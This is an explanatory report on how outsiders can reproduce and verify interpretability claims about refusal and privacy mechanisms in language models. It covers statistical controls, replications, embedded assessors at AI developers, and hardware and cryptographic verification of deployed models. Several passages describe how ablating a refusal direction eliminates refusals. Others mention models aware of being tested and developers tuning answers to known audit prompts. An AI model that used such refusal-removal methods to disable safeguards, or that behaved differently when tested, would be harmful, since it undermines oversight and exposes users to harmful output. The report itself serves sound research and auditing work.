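If a model's weights are open, an outsider can download it and repeat an experiment without the original researchers' help. They need the exact model, the prompts, the code and a record of every choice that could have changed the result. Researchers often leave some of this out. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code, and tried it on 30 projects (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). Over 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, such as a missing file or code that didn't run.

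Published research by people may do better than this, because AI agents had carried out 20 of the 30 projects, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. But some of the failures would be hard to spot in any paper. One report gave a circuit a score of 0.66, which the original agent had calculated from only some of the examples, and the rerun gave 0.72.

### What to publish

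| Item | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and file hash | Developers can change a model without renaming it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. |
| All prompts, and how the researchers split them | Components tend to look better on the prompts that selected them. |
| Chat template and system prompt | Formatting can change how often a model refuses. |
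| Selection code and random seeds | A small difference in code can select other components. |
| List of components | The outsider can test the same components without repeating the search. |
| Place and strength of the intervention | A stronger intervention may work only by damaging the model. |
| Scoring rule and individual scores | Two rules can give different refusal rates for the same replies. |
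| Failed attempts | One success in twenty attempts is weak evidence. |

The code matters because a mistake may not show in a written description. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program meant to switch off one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then mixes them with the matrix W_O. The program set a slice of numbers to zero after the mixing instead of before it, so it removed a little of every head in the layer. A paper could have described either this version or Huang's corrected one as "zeroing one head", but the two versions had entirely different heads in their top five, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.057.

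Formatting can also make a faithful replication look like a failure. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3 7B refused 57.5 per cent of one set of harmful requests before a correction to the code that applied the chat template, and 62 per cent after it. The model refused 25 per cent of another set, which included borderline requests.

Reblitz-Richardson's release is a good example to follow. It includes a plan written before the main measurements, a dated record of later changes, and, for each of 336 data files, a hash and the exact version of the model that produced it. Anyone can recalculate the statistics from the data files without running a model.

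Publishing everything about refusal could help people disable it. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, therefore released code that runs by default on an artificial model with a planted direction. On a real chat model, the code only finds the direction and measures how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An outsider can check the method with this code, but would have to write the rest to check the refusal rates.

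### The order of a replication

An outsider should first try to reproduce the original figure with the original materials. If they also change the prompts and get a different answer, they can't tell whether the finding is fragile or their setup is wrong. An exact match is sometimes possible with small models. Huang reran all three sets of experiments and got result files that were identical except for the time stamps. The longest run took about seven minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. With larger models or randomly sampled replies, the outsider should decide beforehand how close the results must be to count as a match.

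An outsider should write down their predictions before collecting new data. Leung required that removing a refusal direction lower refusals by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 25 points more than removing a random direction. The model also had to refuse at least half of the harmful prompts before any direction was removed. Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40 per cent, so Leung reported that the test was impossible on that model and moved to another instead of relaxing the rule.

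The new prompts should come from people who haven't seen the old ones, so that they don't repeat the same template. An outsider also needs more than one set of matched random controls. On a task that involved repeating a word from earlier in the text, Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 more that took the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. On examples that Huang had not used to choose the heads, switching off a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones. No random set lowered it as much as the chosen heads did, so the *p*-value was (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.001.

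However, the chosen heads may not be specific to copying. Switching them off also hurt arithmetic, and 7.8 per cent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the two tasks. In a larger run that Huang planned in advance, the figure was 27 per cent.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) shows how much a random control can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers measured how much more often models claimed their own replies than replies whose opening someone else had written. In Qwen3 14B, removing a random direction closed this gap about as well as removing the refusal direction. However, the refusal direction brought the two rates together at about 74 per cent, while random directions raised them to 85 and 88 per cent. An outsider who knew only the size of the gap would miss this difference. By contrast, *Abstention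 Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no clear effect from random directions, but this result comes from a single run.

The outsider should then measure abilities that the intervention is not meant to change. Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, trained a small open model, OPT 1.3B, on customer-service messages containing 200 common passwords, and recovered 37 of them. After they edited the layer that seemed most involved, they recovered none, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of ordinary text fell from 40 to 10 per cent. A gentler edit kept accuracy at 32 per cent and left five passwords recoverable. They checked accuracy on only a handful of texts, but the fall to 10 per cent suggests that the first edit removed much more than passwords.

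People also need to read some of the replies, ideally without knowing which ones came from the altered model. In *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized a per layer*, an undated replication on Llama 3.1 8B, a search for refusal phrases counted 15 of 100 replies to harmless prompts as refusals. The author read all 100 and found no real refusals. Many of the prompts left something out, such as the list to sort, and the model replied "I don't see a list". The sample should include both replies that were counted as refusals and replies that weren't, because the scoring rule can misclassify either kind.

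### How much could be chance?

The following calculations are illustrations. If a researcher tested each of the 350,208 neurons that Liu and colleagues searched in Qwen3-4B at the 5 per cent level, and none had anything to do with refusal, about 17,500 would still pass:

350,208 × 0.05 ≈ 17,500

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each neuron must then have a *p*-value below about 0.00000014. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent but may exclude many neurons that matter.

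Méloux and colleagues produced false positives on purpose. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and, with an uncorrected test, found parts of its activations that seemed to track whether a review was positive. Correcting the test would probably remove these results, but a probe on the same network also did better than chance. They therefore recommend running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model and comparing the results.

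A result of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a random control changes none of 100 replies, its true rate of change could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a true rate of 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.3 per cent would take about 1,000 prompts, again with no changes.

Now suppose an ablation changes 40 of 100 refusals, and a random control changes 3 of another 100. The difference is 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of

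0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) = 0.37 ± 0.10

or roughly 27 to 47 points. The ablation clearly does more than the control, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than 37 points.

This formula assumes that the two groups of prompts are independent. Researchers usually run the same prompts in both conditions, and a prompt that the model readily refuses in one is likely to be refused in the other. They then need a paired test, which looks at the prompts whose outcome differs. If *b* of *n* prompts get a refusal only in the first condition and *c* only in the second, the interval is

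(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts under the random control and 50 of the same prompts under the ablation. Treating these as separate groups gives an interval for the difference of −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. But if 11 prompts changed from refusal to an answer and only one changed the other way, the paired interval is 3.5 to 16.5 points. An outsider can't calculate the paired interval if the researchers publish only the totals of 60 and 50.

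*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the numbers needed for a paired test. On one set of 50 test items, the model's reply went wrong 21 times without any intervention and 19 times after the removal of a random direction. The outcome differed on four items, so three replies must have stopped going wrong and one must have started. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5 per cent of the time. The random removal changed the text of 42 of the 50 replies, so it did affect the model, but it had no clear effect on how often replies went wrong.

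### What Tripwire certifies

In August 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, introduced a defence against jailbreaks based on "statistically certified safety neurons". They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 general-knowledge questions. They kept neurons that were more active on the harmful prompts than on the ordinary ones, and tested the difference with

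*t* = (mean on harmful − mean on ordinary) / √(*s*₁²/200 + *s*₂²/200)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations for the two sets. If the means are 1.2 and 1.0 and both standard deviations are 1, *t* is 2. That would just pass an ordinary 5 per cent test, but Qwen2.5 7B has over a million neurons by their count, so they needed a correction.

They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the share of false positives among the neurons that pass. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*-th one a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It then finds the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit, and every neuron up to that position passes. With five neurons, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the *p*-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the first three neurons pass, whereas only the first would pass a Bonferroni correction.

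The certificate means only that, under the procedure's usual assumptions, on average no more than 5 per cent of the neurons that pass have no real difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt. A neuron could pass because the harmful prompts were worded differently or tended to end in a different token, and switching it off might have no effect on refusal.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmful and ordinary prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron, so the certificate rules out few neurons. To narrow the set, the researchers dropped neurons that were also active on the general-knowledge questions, ranked the rest by how well each separated harmful from ordinary prompts, and kept the top 1,000 or 2,500.

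A separate experiment showed that these neurons affect refusal by holding them at their average activations for harmful prompts. With 2,500 neurons held this way in Llama 2 7B, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 43 to 0.8 per cent, but the model also refused 15 per cent of ordinary requests. With 3,589 neurons chosen by a probe, 3.3 per cent of attacks succeeded and the model refused 8.8 per cent of ordinary requests. The selected neurons can clearly trigger refusals, but almost every neuron's activation differs between harmful and ordinary prompts, so an outsider should also try holding 2,500 random neurons at their own averages for harmful prompts.

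### Testing circuits and search methods

Reporting a circuit is a stronger claim than reporting a list of neurons. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three strict tests for circuits. On a given example, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it. The scores of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's scores. Finally, every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections from a randomly added path.

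They tested two circuits that researchers had built into models and four that researchers had discovered. Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, one for repeating earlier text passed two tests, one for completing programming documentation passed one, and two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. One of the GPT-2 circuits, for choosing a later year, worked as well with half its connections removed. Even so, both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so the original researchers had found something real. Passing either of the first two tests is limited evidence, because a circuit passes when the data show no problem, and a small dataset may miss one.

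Comparing search methods is harder because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers measure success in incompatible ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a common benchmark with fixed prompts and a private test set, so that nobody can tune a method to the answers. It scores a circuit by

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

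They measured this at sizes from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and averaged the distance from 1. On a GPT-2 task of choosing the right name to end a sentence, random circuits were off by 0.75 and those found by the best gradient-based methods by about 0.03. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

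MIB's tasks are choosing names, doing arithmetic, and answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. None of these is a safety behaviour, so a method that does well on them still needs testing on refusal, privacy or tool calls.

Repeating the search can also produce a different circuit, even if the original was faithful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the full search on each. The circuits often differed substantially. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run this test and report the average overlap between circuits. An outsider could use that figure to judge how closely a new circuit should match the published one.

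### Replications of the refusal and privacy findings

Small replications have reproduced the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Leung found that removing such a direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100 per cent to zero, while removing a random direction left the rate unchanged. Adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 16 to 84 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when a random vector of the same length was added. The comparison for adding is more informative, because removing a random direction barely changes the activations. A repeat with newly sampled prompts gave similar results.

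In Llama 3.1 8B, the results depend on the method. *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized a per layer* found the strongest direction in layer 12, as Arditi and colleagues had. Removing that direction throughout the network stopped all real refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Removing each layer's own direction worked about as well, even when the author skipped layer 12. The author concludes that no single layer is necessary, but skipping one layer is a weak test of this, because the next layer's edit can remove whatever the skipped layer left in the residual stream.

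Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of only one layer in each model. Refusals fell to zero in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama, where later layers may have rebuilt the direction that the edit removed. The edit also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent, while random edits of the same size left it at about 75.

Privacy neurons have had much less scrutiny. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment in which Wu and colleagues switched off neurons in BERT to suppress telephone numbers. Anyone attempting one should vary the number of neurons, since switching off more reduced leaks further but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They could also repeat the experiment on a model with planted data, like those in *LACUNA*, to check whether the method finds where the data was planted.

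## How could outsiders check claims about a closed model?

Outsiders can't download a model whose weights are private to repeat an experiment on it. Most can only send it prompts and read its replies, which is enough to refute some claims about its components but not to show that a particular component causes a behaviour. To show that, an independent researcher has to change the component, which requires the developer's cooperation. The researcher also needs to know that the model they examined is the one the public uses.

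### What prompts and replies can settle

Goel and colleagues reported that a statement of harmful intent made Claude 3.5 Haiku much less accurate on two-option questions, and that suppressing one feature restored most of its accuracy. An outsider with the same questions and ordinary access to the model could check the drop but not the recovery, because suppressing a feature requires access to the model's internals.

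Outsiders could also test the explanation indirectly. If options lose attention because they look harmful, as Goel and colleagues think, the model should make more mistakes when the right option looks more harmful than the wrong one. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong. But a successful prediction wouldn't rule out other explanations. For example, a late layer that lowered the score of any harmful-looking option could produce the same replies without involving attention heads.

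A developer can also give outsiders the probabilities of possible next tokens. From these, outsiders can see how close a model came to refusing, which they can't learn from a count of refusals, but they still can't switch a component off.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes other weaknesses of testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. An auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test prompts could also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, lists models' awareness of being tested as another problem.

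*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are easy to repeat, reflect how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. They may be the best available evidence of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The paper treats them as the minimum for an informative audit. Checking a claim about which parts of the model are behind a behavior requires more than these tests.

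### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues call unrestricted access to a model's weights, activations and gradients "white-box". They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. By their account, mechanistic interpretability requires one or the other. In practice, a developer could offer outsiders four kinds of access:

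| Access | What outsiders can test | What the developer can withhold | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted experiments | The effect of changing any component the service exposes | Weights, training data, and some layers or model versions | Activations or harmful replies could leak |
| Supervised visit | An agreed claim, with the visitors' own prompts and controls | Failed searches and anything outside the agreed scope | A few people see secrets for a short time |
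| Embedded assessors | How staff arrived at the claim, and how the components changed during training | Whatever the contract excludes, and evidence redacted from the report | More people have lasting access to more secrets |
| Full weights | Any claim about what the network computes | Training records and the surrounding software | Nobody can recall a copied file |

In a hosted experiment, an outsider sends a program that specifies the prompts, the components and the change to make to those components. The developer runs it and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already works this way for large open models. For a closed model, the developer could return only the number of refusals after ablating the named components and the number after ablating matched random ones. Comparing the two would test whether the named components affect refusal more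 than random ones do, without revealing the weights.

A service that ran only approved tests would be safer but less useful. The main doubt about most circuits is whether a different circuit would pass the same tests, and outsiders can't investigate that without searching the network freely. They also have to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model.

AI developers have hosted supervised visits before, though not to check claims about which parts of a model are behind a behavior. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Another joined someone from Redwood Research for a similar exercise at OpenAI. Three weeks could be long enough to repeat one ablation with new prompts and proper controls. But visitors might never learn if the developer had tried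 twenty other sets of components before finding one that worked.

Embedded assessors could find out when a refusal circuit formed, because they can read internal documents and talk to the researchers. They could also examine checkpoints from different stages of training. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators of AI misbehaviour to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it, and to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. An assessor tracing a refusal circuit would need much the same access.

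Full weights allow the most thorough test of a network, but they don't include the records of how researchers chose a result. They are also the most dangerous thing to share, because anyone who obtained a copy could train the safeguards away. Attackers target even organisations that handle secrets professionally. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, then in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses.

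### Assessors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will assess risks and publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the team's six members have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

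These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Readers may be unable to check the evidence even when an outside assessor has the right to publish. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

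Suppose an assessor reported that a claim about a refusal circuit had "passed" but couldn't publish the size of the effect or the result of the control test on random components. Readers couldn't tell whether the circuit's components accounted for most refusals or had only slightly more effect than random ones. The assessor could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that certain figures will be public, including the number of components, the change in refusals and the effect of matched controls.

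### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive resources that depend on what each evaluation needs and can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

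Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, whether training encourages this, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

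Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules could matter for a claim about where in the model a behavior such as refusal is located, because an employee's account may be the only evidence that earlier searches failed.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to selected checkpoints and monitoring records. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitors again.

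Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit, can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, controls its own report and can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, can request redactions, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

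Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training and will publish some findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The findings could still be right, but finding faults for a developer to fix is a different job from independently testing the developer's published claims.

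No assessor appears to have published a test of whether a behaviour is located in the part of the model that the developer names. METR's published work up to 5 November consists mainly of risk reviews, evaluations of models' abilities and tests of monitoring systems. The announced work of Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI covers behaviour, training and monitoring. Goodfire's results are not yet available.

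Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. If a developer claimed that ablating a named set of neurons halves refusals in ordinary use, and that no matched random set does the same, an assessor could run both kinds of ablation on new prompts and report whether either part of the claim failed.

### What developers may reasonably withhold

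Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as its use of computing power, are commercially sensitive. The security argument applies directly to maps of refusal, because someone who had stolen the weights could use a precise map to disable the safeguards. Such a map might also help people design jailbreaks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

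These are good reasons to keep a list of components private, and sometimes to delay a report. They are weaker reasons to withhold effect sizes or the results of controls, because these would give an attacker little help. A developer could show the assessor the exact components and publish only the figures.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company negotiates its own terms.

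Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the work, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for these models also agree, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Under the code, evaluation teams should get adequate access, which can include activations and gradients where appropriate, though developers may take the security risks into account. Neither the law nor the code gives researchers in general a right to inspect a closed model, or requires anyone to test a claim about which parts of a model are behind a behaviour.

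### Matching hashes

An assessor may examine one version of a model while the public uses another. Three techniques can help rule this out, but none can show that the assessor has interpreted the model correctly.

The easiest check uses a hash of the model's weights, which the developer publishes. The assessor computes the hash of the files they are examining and compares the two. If they match, the assessor has the weights that the developer named, and the developer can't later claim that the assessment covered a different file. Calculating the hash takes very little computation compared with running the model.

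A user of a hosted model can't check its weights against a published hash, because they never see the file on the developer's servers. The developer could publish the hash of one model and run another. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the chat formatting or any filters, all of which can change how often the system refuses. And if the developer compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes even though the model behaves almost the same.

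### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed environment with encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement about what it is running, called an attestation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this to connect an audit to the model that later answers users:

1. The sealed environment starts, and the chip signs a record of the software inside it. The developer and the auditor check this record.
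2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and data. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment computes hashes of both, runs the test and produces one overall result. It publishes a signed statement linking the result to the hashes.
4. When the model goes into use, another sealed environment checks that its weights match the audited hash. It then gives users a signed statement with each reply.

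Schnabl and colleagues ran tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, but the test program could in principle run an ablation, which disables chosen components of the model. An auditor could supply secret prompts and a list of components, and get back the change in refusals without seeing the weights. This would work better for checking an already specified claim than for searching for new components, because each further result reveals more about the model.

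The prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor of the same power and $0.12 on the GPU, which made the sealed environment about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, that technology couldn't spread a model across several GPUs.

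The proof system required compressing the weights of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 4 bits each. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. The system can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that both use the same components to refuse. An assessor would therefore have to repeat the ablation on the version in use.

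Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such hardware, and a single compromised chip could expose the weights.

### Proving a computation

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions, introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that lets someone check a computation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs, such as the model's weights.

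The provider computes a commitment, a code that fixes which weights it must use without revealing them. After the model replies to a prompt, the provider generates a proof that those weights produced the reply. The user then checks the proof against the commitment. If the provider used another model, it couldn't produce a valid proof.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how much time, storage and GPU capacity FlashProve needs. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Computing the commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds. Generating proofs required about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model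 normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

That is far too expensive for every reply, but a provider could prove a random sample. Suppose it secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its replies, and outsiders demanded proofs for 300 replies chosen at random after the provider had sent them. The chance that at least one came from the other model would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

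If proving that the right model produced a reply takes 72 times as much computing as generating the reply, proving one reply in every 1,000 would add only about 7 per cent to the provider's computing. The provider must not be able to predict which replies outsiders will choose to check, or it could use the right model only for those.

FlashProve has a second, slower checking program, written in the proof assistant Lean, which agreed with the first on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formal protocol and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand. An assessor would also have to confirm that the commitment came from the weights they had examined.

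Even then, the proof would cover an ordinary reply, not an experiment on the model's components. To prove the result of an ablation, the provider would need a version of the system that covered the altered computation, and would have to run that version on the control ablations too.
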